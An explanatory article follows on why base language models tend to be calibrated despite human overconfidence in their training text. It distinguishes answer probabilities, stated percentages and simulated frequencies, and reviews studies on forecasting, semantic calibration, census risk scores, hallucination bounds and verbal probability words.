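# Calibration of language model probabilities and human bias in the training text

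## The puzzle: why a model trained on human judgements might be calibrated at all

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. The idea comes from statistics and the psychology of judgement, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these models questions whose answers they cannot easily check. If a model's confidence tracked its accuracy, they would know which answers to doubt.

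A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training begins with an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. Over a large body of text, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in such contexts. A base model has had only this training. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which uses example answers, human or automated ratings, or rewards for correct results.

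*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes base models as "reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks". This is puzzling because psychologists have reported since at least the 1970s that people's confidence differs systematically from their accuracy, and a model of human text might be expected to repeat those errors.

### Measuring calibration

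Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong.

Two measures of miscalibration recur in this field. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive; a negative difference is underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

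ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in the group − confidence in the group|

Here n is the number of predictions in a group and N is the total number of predictions. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 answers and 90% to each of another 100, and 75 answers in each group are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, but the ECE is 0.15 because confidence and accuracy differ by 15 points in each group.

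A model can drive ECE towards zero by giving its overall test accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ECE also depends on where the experimenter sets the boundaries between groups. The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true frequencies.

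The blogger dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, uses a fair coin to show what calibration leaves out. One person always gives heads a 50% chance. Another always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) splits the score into three parts. The first depends only on how often the event happens, and for a fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second, which is added, is the average squared calibration gap, and it is zero for both people. The third, which is subtracted, is resolution, the degree to which the predictions separate the cases that happen from the cases that don't. Resolution is zero for the person who always says 50% and 0.25 for the one who is always right. Calling a model calibrated is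 therefore a fairly modest claim, since it could be true of a model with no information about the coin.

### How people's confidence goes wrong

In a typical experiment, volunteers answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and write down the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. According to a summary by Koriat and colleagues, answers rated 70% likely to be correct are usually right about 60% of the time, and those rated 90% about 75% of the time. In one set of studies, people were wrong on about a fifth of the answers they said they were certain of, and they were willing to bet money on that certainty.

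Some of the error comes from how people handle evidence. When Koriat and colleagues asked volunteers to write a reason against the answer they had chosen, calibration improved. Writing a reason in favour of the answer did not improve it, presumably because people look for such reasons anyway.

Overconfidence also grows as tasks get harder and turns into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, which may be partly a statistical artefact. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 35 people answered 500 questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The experimenters set the difficulty in advance from the ratio of the two numbers being compared, so two cities of similar size made a hard question. The twelve participants without training in the task had an average confidence of 74.1% and got 68.4% right.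 They said they were certain of 22.4% of their answers and were right on 85% of those. On the easy half of the test, ten of the twelve were underconfident. Their average confidence changed only about 37% as much between the hard and easy halves as their accuracy did.

Eight participants in the same experiment studied probability judgement professionally or worked with people who did. They were well aware of overconfidence, and all eight were underconfident. On average, they were 68.2% confident and 75.0% correct. The size and even the direction of human error therefore depend on who is making the judgements.

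People also prefer round numbers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey that asks older people for the percent chance of events such as losing a job or living to 75. The answers cluster at multiples of 10 and 5. About half the respondents give finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and 25 and 75 are more common than other numbers ending in 5. According to the linguistic research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers round for simplicity or to signal that they do not know the exact value, and listeners usually take a multiple of five as approximate.

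### The argument from imitation

Dynomight's post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 6 November 2023. In the comments, Tao Lin said that chat models have poor calibration while base models are in some cases perfectly calibrated. Dynomight found this intuitive, reasoning that next-token training rewards good probabilities for single tokens, and percentages are made of tokens, so the percentages should be good too.

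A commenter named Sune disagreed, and persuaded dynomight. Sune could see why a model might do well if one had it continue a story many times and counted the endings. A model that writes down a number is doing something else. For the number to be calibrated, the predictions in the training text would have to be calibrated, and that seemed to Sune very unlikely. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A base model learns to match the text that people write.
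2. The probabilities that people write are miscalibrated.
3. So the probabilities that a base model writes should be miscalibrated in the same way.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "calibrated". Suppose the training text has a thousand places where a writer makes a claim and then gives it a chance of being true. In 400 of them the writer puts "90%", and 300 of those 400 claims are true, which is the hit rate Koriat and colleagues report for that level of confidence. A base model that has learned this text perfectly gives "90%" a probability of 0.4 as the next token. This is exactly right as a prediction about the text, and can be called calibration to text. But when the model itself writes "90%" after claims as reliable as the writers' were, only 75% of the claims are true, so the model is an overconfident forecaster despite its excellent calibration to text. Another commenter,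 justinpombrio, drew the same conclusion about truthful percentages: "It doesn't follow from its token stream being well calibrated relative to text."

Justinpombrio's own example was rounding. If people rounded every probability to the nearest 10%, a faithful imitator would too, and this would limit how well calibrated it could be, though only loosely. Among the claims that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rounds to 70%, the true chances lie between 65% and 75%, and if they are spread evenly over that range, about 70% of the claims still come true. Rounding mainly removes the distinction between 65% and 75%. Under the same assumption, it adds about 0.1² / 12, or 0.0008, to the Brier score, compared with a score of 0.25 for always saying 50%. It does more harm near the ends of the scale, where a 3% chance becomes 0%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability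 Assessment*, tested cruder categories on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that coarsening the numbers to match common verbal expressions consistently reduced accuracy. Overconfidence is still the main support for the argument from imitation.

The Oregon experiment is limited evidence that people write miscalibrated probabilities, because its volunteers were answering trivia questions. Models also learn from weather forecasts, betting odds and medical statistics, and a laboratory result about trivia doesn't show how well calibrated those are. A base model also adapts to context, so it may give different percentages after a passage in the style of a professional forecaster than after a boast in a sports forum. If the argument is right, a model's written probabilities should therefore have the errors of whichever writers the context resembles, rather than one fixed amount of overconfidence.

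### GPT-4 on 5,000 Manifold questions

In the post that started the discussion, Dynomight tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where users create prediction markets on any topic. The test used only markets that resolved after 1 January 2022, then GPT-4's stated knowledge cutoff. The prompt described the model as an expert "superforecaster", the term for people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and required a number between 0 and 1 for every question.

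GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it put at 20% happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened about 60–75% of the time. It was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on questions about users' personal lives. But the results by subject are noisy, because dynomight divided the 5,000 questions among 320 combinations of subject and probability range, which left about 16 questions in each. Many of the questions were also poor. One consisted of the words "test question", and another was about whether its author would reach a New York airport by two o'clock on a particular Saturday.

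Calibration aside, the forecasts contained little information. One commenter estimated from the charts that the average Brier score was barely below 0.25. Another quoted a separate study that entered GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament from July to October 2023. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the human forecasters, and its forecasts did not differ significantly from assigning 50% to every question.

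The Manifold result may even overstate how well the model forecasts. The commenter dschwarz pointed out that GPT-4 sometimes seemed to have information about major events after its official cutoff, which might explain why it did better on politics than on science. Dynomight could not rule this out, but would have expected leaked answers to produce sharper forecasts, whereas the advantage on politics was mostly in calibration.

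The test is useful as history and shows an early chat model making an error that looks human, but it is weak evidence for or against the argument from imitation. The GPT-4 that dynomight used had gone through post-training, so its overconfidence could come from human text, from the later training, or from having to forecast events about which it had almost no information.

### Three kinds of probability

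One commenter on the post asked why dynomight had not looked at the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". That would have been a different measurement. At least three quantities can be called "the model's probability", and the same model can give a different value for each.

The answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to an answer, summed over different wordings where needed. An experimenter reads it from the model's calculations. The stated probability is what the model writes in its reply, as a number or a word such as "likely". The simulated frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model produces a given outcome when instructed to draw a sample or act out a scenario.

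Imagine asking a model whether a certain ferry will leave on time. At the point where the answer begins, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Asked how likely a punctual departure is, it writes "90%". Asked to act out the morning at the harbour and report what happened, it produces "yes" in 100 runs out of 100. These values are compatible because each instruction puts different text in front of the model, and so leads to a different distribution over what comes next. Now suppose that the same three values came up for a thousand ferries, and that 700 of them left on time:

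| Quantity | Value for "yes" | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Stated probability | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Simulated frequency | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

It would be equally fair to call this model perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident. When it writes 90%, it gets the same Brier score as it would by writing 50% every time.

Real models show such differences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated written ones, or the reverse, and that users normally see only the written ones. The two also differ in rounding, which is a habit of human writers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared them in GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all post-trained. The models' written confidence was frequently a multiple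 of 5%, while fewer than 1% of their token probabilities were.

The argument from imitation concerns stated probabilities, because people write those in text and a model would copy them. The measurements usually cited against it concern answer probabilities. In the LessWrong thread, two commenters answered justinpombrio with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, whose calibration chart for the base model uses multiple-choice questions and takes the probability of each answer letter as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also presents a theory that predicts calibrated answer probabilities from next-token training. Neither the chart nor the theory requires that anyone ever wrote down a calibrated percentage, so OpenAI's chart would look the same even if Sune and justinpombrio were entirely right about the numbers a base model writes.

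## The probability a model gives to an answer

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested T5, a Google language model that outperformed GPT-3 on some question-answering datasets, and found that the probabilities T5 gave its answers poorly matched how often they were right. The match improved when the researchers phrased each candidate answer in several ways and added relevant retrieved text.

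Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results, though these depended heavily on the format of the questions. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers took the probability of each letter as the model's probability for that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, and on separate tests of reading and logic. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt contained solved examples. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

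Letters help because each option is a single token. In free text, the probability of one answer is spread over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way of writing it. Kadavath and colleagues therefore did not expect calibrated answers unless the options appeared in the prompt. For open questions, they had the model write an answer, asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". With solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated on tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming, although the models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were.

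### Proper losses and easy gains

Nobody had trained these base models to be calibrated. The leading explanation for their calibration starts from the loss, the penalty used in next-token training.

A loss is proper if a forecaster who knows the true chance of an event gets the lowest expected penalty by giving exactly that chance. The squared error behind the Brier score is proper, and so is the negative logarithm in next-token training. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, the expected distance for a forecast v is

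0.6 × (1 − v) + 0.4 × v = 0.6 − 0.2v

This is lowest at v = 1, so a forecaster who faced that penalty would do best to claim certainty.

Training with a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. The guarantee covers only the best possible predictor, which gives the true chance in every case, and no real model comes close to that. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that, with a single input x, fits an S-shaped curve. Two classes are equally common. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The true chance of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. A smooth S-shaped curve can't follow those jumps, and the curve with the lowest logarithmic loss is badly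 miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

A predictor is calibrated if nobody can lower its loss merely by relabelling its probabilities, a property that Błasiok and colleagues call local optimality. Suppose a model gives 70% to many answers and only 60% of them are right. Replacing every 70% with 60% would require no new knowledge about the questions, but it would cut the average squared error on those answers from 0.25 to 0.24 and the average logarithmic loss from 0.696 to 0.673.

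Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when replacing each forecast value with another can't lower its expected loss. A loss is strictly proper if forecasting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. If the event happens in a share v of the cases that received forecast v, no other number can do better for those cases. If it happens at a different rate, replacing v with that rate lowers the loss. A predictor can pass this test while being far from the best possible one, for example by giving every coin toss a 50% chance of heads.

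Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also proves an approximate version. This version allows only smooth relabellings and uses a smoothed measure of calibration error. For squared error, the square of the calibration error is at most the amount by which smooth relabelling could reduce the loss. If no smooth relabelling could reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

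The argument that training removes these easy gains is only heuristic. A few extra layers of a neural network could compute a smooth relabelling. If one would have noticeably lowered the loss, developers of a state-of-the-art model have probably already trained it far enough to achieve that reduction. Logistic regression cannot represent the extra function. An earlier generation of image classifiers could, but was still poorly calibrated, which Błasiok and colleagues attribute to small datasets. Developers trained those models until they fitted their examples almost perfectly, and by then a low loss on the training images no longer meant a low loss on new ones. Many large language models see each piece of text only once, so their loss on training text stays close to their loss on new text.

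### From tokens to meanings

A language model's confidence in an answer is harder to adjust than a single number from a classifier, because the model only produces probabilities for next tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a November 2025 paper from a team at Apple, extends the argument to free text. It starts with a function that sorts every possible reply to a question into classes by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one class. The class with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer, and that total counts as its confidence.

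The team then proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its loss on them. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of every wording of the model's top answer together, based only on the model's confidence in that answer. The result holds for any way of sorting replies into classes.

To apply the theorem to actual models, the team assumes that base models have already made nearly all the adjustments that are easy for them to learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a similar but weaker result, that minimising the loss over slightly larger models removes the gains that small models can represent.

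It remains to say when an adjustment is easy to learn. Take a model that answers a question about the capital of Australia with Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time, and suppose that 60% would be the right level of confidence. The model opens its reply with "It's" half the time, with "Canberra" 35% of the time and with "Sydney" 15% of the time. After "It's", it continues with Canberra in 70% of cases. To bring the total for Canberra down to 60%, the model has to change its tokens unevenly:

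| Token | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| "It's" as the opening | 50% | 50% |
| "Canberra" as the opening | 35% | 30% |
| "Sydney" as the opening | 15% | 20% |
| "Canberra" after "It's" | 70% | 60% |

In general, the new probability of a token is proportional to p × (1 − g + r × g). Here p is the old probability, g is the chance that the reply will give the top answer after this token, and r is the factor by which the adjustment multiplies the odds of that answer, about 0.64 in the example. The model therefore needs a value for g at every point in its reply, including the beginning. This requires information about how likely the model is to give each answer, but not about which answer is correct.

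The team proves that a model with these values could make the adjustment with a small extra circuit. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training would produce it. The full argument from a model that can predict its own answers to a calibrated model is therefore a conjecture, with one step fully proved and the others partly proved.

The conjecture leads to three predictions:

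1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, in a single word or in a full sentence.
2. Post-training that replaces the next-token loss with rewards or preference ratings may break calibration.
3. Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, may break it too, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its final answer before working it out.

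### More than 650 evaluations

The Apple team tested the predictions on models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought. For each question they drew 50 replies from the model's unaltered distribution and grouped them by meaning, using simple text matching for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the answer key. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE.

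Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style and on all four datasets. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. With sampled answers, a small model can be calibrated because its answers vary when it is likely to be wrong, so its confidence and accuracy are both low. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, as the theory allows.

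Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. On the grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the 50 replies. That share is too low as a confidence in the majority answer, but it would be close to accurate for a single reply, because a reply drawn at random is right about as often as the almost always correct answer appears. Whether the model counts as calibrated therefore depends on whether the user reads one reply or takes a vote among many.

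The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the theory, but the comparison has only 15 points, from five models and three answer styles on one dataset. Most of the points with high calibration error came from chain-of-thought, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference in calibration between reasoning and direct answers, which could have other causes.

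In a related 2022 experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, the chance that their answer would be correct. This worked well on the kind of question used in training. On new kinds of task, the estimates still separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated. The conjecture requires less of a model, since a model can predict that it will say Canberra without knowing whether Canberra is right.

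### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

Next-token training scores a model against what the text contains, and some of that text is wrong. A made-up example shows what follows. Suppose a model learns the answers to 100 questions from text in which writers disagree. On 70 of the questions, 70% of the text gives the true answer. On the other 30, 70% of the text repeats a popular myth. A model that matches its text perfectly has these results:

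| Questions | Top answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary questions | The truth | 70% | 100% |
| 30 questions with a myth | The myth | 70% | 0% |
| All 100 | | 70% | 70% |

This model is underconfident by 30 points on the ordinary questions and overconfident by 70 points on the myths. It has learned every popular error in its text, yet its ECE over the whole test is zero, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would call it perfectly calibrated.

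The model's confidence matches its accuracy in the example only because of the mix of questions. With 50 ordinary questions and 50 myths, the model would match its text just as well and still have 70% confidence, but its accuracy would be 50%. Calibration to truth also requires the majority of writers to be right about as often as the size of the majority suggests. Better training wouldn't help with the myths. Even a model that could tell myths from ordinary questions would raise its loss by preferring the truth, because the text usually continues with the myth.

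A model can be well calibrated even when the people who wrote its training text were overconfident, in large part because its probabilities depend on how many writers gave each answer, not on how certain they felt. Suppose a hundred writers all feel certain about the capital of Australia, and 70 of them write Canberra and 30 write Sydney. A model that matches how often they gave each answer gives Canberra a probability of 70%. Their disagreement can be a fair guide to how hard the question is, even though every one of them may be overconfident. But when most writers share an error, the model gives a high probability to the wrong answer.

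Base models are well calibrated even against answer keys, which contain the truth. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* strictly covers only questions and answers from the training distribution, but the team thinks pretraining text is so large and varied that models behave as if they had trained on the test sets too. This is plausible for trivia and school mathematics, where most written answers are presumably correct. The solved examples in the prompt probably also help, because they make it look like a text with correct answers.

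The team names TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, as a dataset that doesn't meet this condition, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory. Yet Kadavath and colleagues had reported good calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered options. Their result is also compatible with the theory, which gives conditions under which calibration should appear but doesn't imply that it must fail elsewhere. The result suggests that models don't always repeat a myth in proportion to its popularity. One possible reason is that text with lettered options and a marked answer often comes from exams, whose answer keys are more reliable than ordinary conversation. A model could therefore give a myth a lower probability in that format than in a chat about the same subject.

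### Next words and household incomes

Trivia questions have one right answer, so the only uncertainty is whether the model has learned it. Other tasks are inherently uncertain, and base models have done worse on some of them.

Predicting the next word is the task closest to language models' training. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compares people's guesses with words sampled from language models. The guesses come from the Provo Corpus, in which an average of 40 people read each of 2,687 beginnings, taken from 55 English passages, and guessed the next word. The paper measures the difference with total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each word. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

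The average distance from the human guesses was 0.64 for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 0.61 for BLOOM, a much larger model with 176 billion parameters. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42. Much of that must be sampling noise, because each half had only about 20 people, but the models were clearly further from the human guesses than the halves were from each other. The mismatch was largest where the context allowed many continuations. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring the distances down to the human level.

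GPT-2 did much better on ECE. Measured against the word that actually came next in the passage, its ECE was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human guesses. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should not rely on ECE for this kind of task. In the terms used here, GPT-2 was well calibrated to text on average but matched human variation poorly in individual contexts.

People who guess a word are doing something different from the author, who knows what the sentence will mean, so even a very good model of written text need not match their guesses. Ilia and Aziz also trained GPT-2 further on some of the Provo passages, and the distance did not shrink. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result does not rule out the difference between guessing and writing.

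Census data are a harder test because the correct probabilities come from a population. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built folktexts, a software package that turns records from the American Community Survey into prompts. In the main task, each prompt contains ten features of one person, such as age and sex, and a question about whether the person's yearly income was above or below $50,000. People with the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect predictor would often give an intermediate probability. The researchers tested 17 models, eight of them base models, on 160,000 people. They used the probabilities each model gave to the two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options.

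The best base model, Llama 3 70B, gave a randomly chosen person above the line a higher score than a randomly chosen person below it 86% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records. But the base models had ECEs of 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression. Their scores clustered around 0.5, which overstated how uncertain the outcomes were. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 37% of the people were above the line. Giving every person a 37% chance would result in an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.23. Three of the eight base models had a worse Brier score.

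A simple relabelling would have lowered these models' loss a great deal on census prompts, so they still had easy gains to make there. That doesn't refute the theory, because training removes easy gains on the training text, where exam-style questions about the income of one anonymous American are presumably rare. It does limit how far the good results on trivia carry over. Lettered options, often without solved examples, were enough for good calibration in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues, but not on the census prompts.

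Asking for the probability as a number gave mixed results for base models. ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in Mixtral 8x7B and rose from 0.20 to 0.36 in Mistral 7B. Cruz and colleagues also found that errors differed between groups, as in the myth example. With lettered options, a post-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores averaging 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about newer ones.

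### Why calibrated models still produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model must make things up about some kinds of fact, even if its training text contains no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They use a form of calibration to text, in which the pieces of information that a model generates with a given probability should appear in natural language at that same rate, on average.

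The argument relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. We can estimate the chance that the next such statement is about somebody new by removing one of the 1,000 at random and treating it as the next one. The person it describes is absent from the remaining 999 exactly when their birthday appeared once, which happens 20% of the time. A model calibrated to this kind of text must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess those birthdays, and nearly all the guesses will be wrong.

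Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability, they prove that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. The paper also describes a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so the bound can't be improved much.

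The miscalibration term δ measures how much the model and the training text differ in the share of responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, for much the same reason that Błasiok and colleagues give for calibration in general. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all those responses by a constant would lower the loss. A small δ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, so the result applies even to roughly calibrated models.

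A model can give wrong answers even when the probabilities it assigns to them are accurate. A model with no information about someone's birthday can give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Whichever date it produces, it will be right about once in 365 times, so the probability is accurate, but the reader sees only the date. The uncertainty shows when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

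This argument does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training text, or to facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to errors on these, although a model may be too limited to learn them. The proofs also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text includes popular myths, which add further errors.

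Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It would also be a poor model of text, since people state birthdays far more often than it would, and its δ would be large. Post-training can make a model more like this system, with some loss of calibration to text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by rewarding guesses.

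## The probability a model states in words or numbers

Training rewards a base model for predicting the number a text's author wrote, whether or not the author's claim was true. The theoretical case for calibrated answer probabilities therefore does not apply to the percentages that a model writes.

Correcting the overconfidence of writers in the training text would raise the model's loss. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage 40% of writers give a claim's probability as "90%" and 2% give it as "75%", but 75% of the claims are true whichever number the writer gives. Suppose also that each number is one token. A model that matches the text gives "90%" a probability of 0.4 and "75%" a probability of 0.02. If it swapped these probabilities, it would write the accurate number far more often, but its average loss would rise by 0.38 × ln 20, or about 1.1. Further training on the same text would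 undo the correction.

Percentages that a model copies from its training text would be unreliable even if every author were perfectly calibrated, because they describe the author's knowledge, not the model's. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. A person who writes "I'm 99% sure" after easy arithmetic is probably right, but a model that copies the phrase after its own answer may well be wrong. If GPT-3 had copied perfectly calibrated people, it would have been overconfident about arithmetic and underconfident about computer security.

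### Human habits in written percentages

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in part of the Pile, a popular public collection of pretraining text. The counts peak at multiples of 5 and 10, and 50%, 95% and 100% are especially common. The counts include every use of a percentage, such as "100% organic", "95% confidence interval" and web code that sets the width of a page, so they don't show how confident people claim to be.

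People also use "100%" in ways that have little to do with probability. After removing computer code, Zhou and colleagues read 100 examples of its use in question and answer posts. The writer negated the number in 44 of them, and half of those 44 were admissions of doubt such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 expressed complete certainty.

GPT-3 seems to have picked up some of these habits. When the researchers added "I'm 90% sure it's" to the end of trivia questions, the model completed the sentence correctly 57% of the time. Its accuracy was usually highest when the number was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. Phrases without numbers had a similar effect. After "I'm certain it's", GPT-3 was right 42% of the time, compared with 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

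The experimenters supplied these phrases, so the results do not measure the model's own confidence. They suggest that a claim of certainty affected GPT-3's answers by indicating what kind of text it was continuing. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" appear 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Someone who writes "I'm sure it's a simple error" is usually asking for help. Zhou and colleagues offer this pattern as a possible explanation but did not test it by changing the training text. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which got 82% of the trivia questions right after hedged phrases and 79% after confident ones.

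Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, had five models answer questions from eight datasets and give their confidence as a percentage. Most of the percentages were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The models' accuracy was much lower than their stated confidence, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4.

Even a low ECE could mislead in these tests. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right when it wrote out its reasoning, and it gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

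Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. The preference for multiples of 5 supports this, since Michael and colleagues found almost no such rounding in token probabilities. The concentration between 80% and 100% is weaker evidence, because 50% is one of the most common percentages in the Pile but the models seldom wrote it. Most of the models had also been post-trained, which might favour confident replies.

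### What "unlikely" means to a model

Words such as "likely" allow a more direct comparison with people, because psychologists have long asked people to translate them into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to do the same for eleven expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

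The other words also tended to get higher numbers from models than from people. This is visible in pairs of opposites, whose two readings would add up to 100 if they were mirror images:

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely / very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| improbable / probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
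| unlikely / likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The shift may be about two points larger on average for negative words, but Petridis and colleagues regard this as suggestive because the statistical evidence is borderline. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the word represents when the model uses it.

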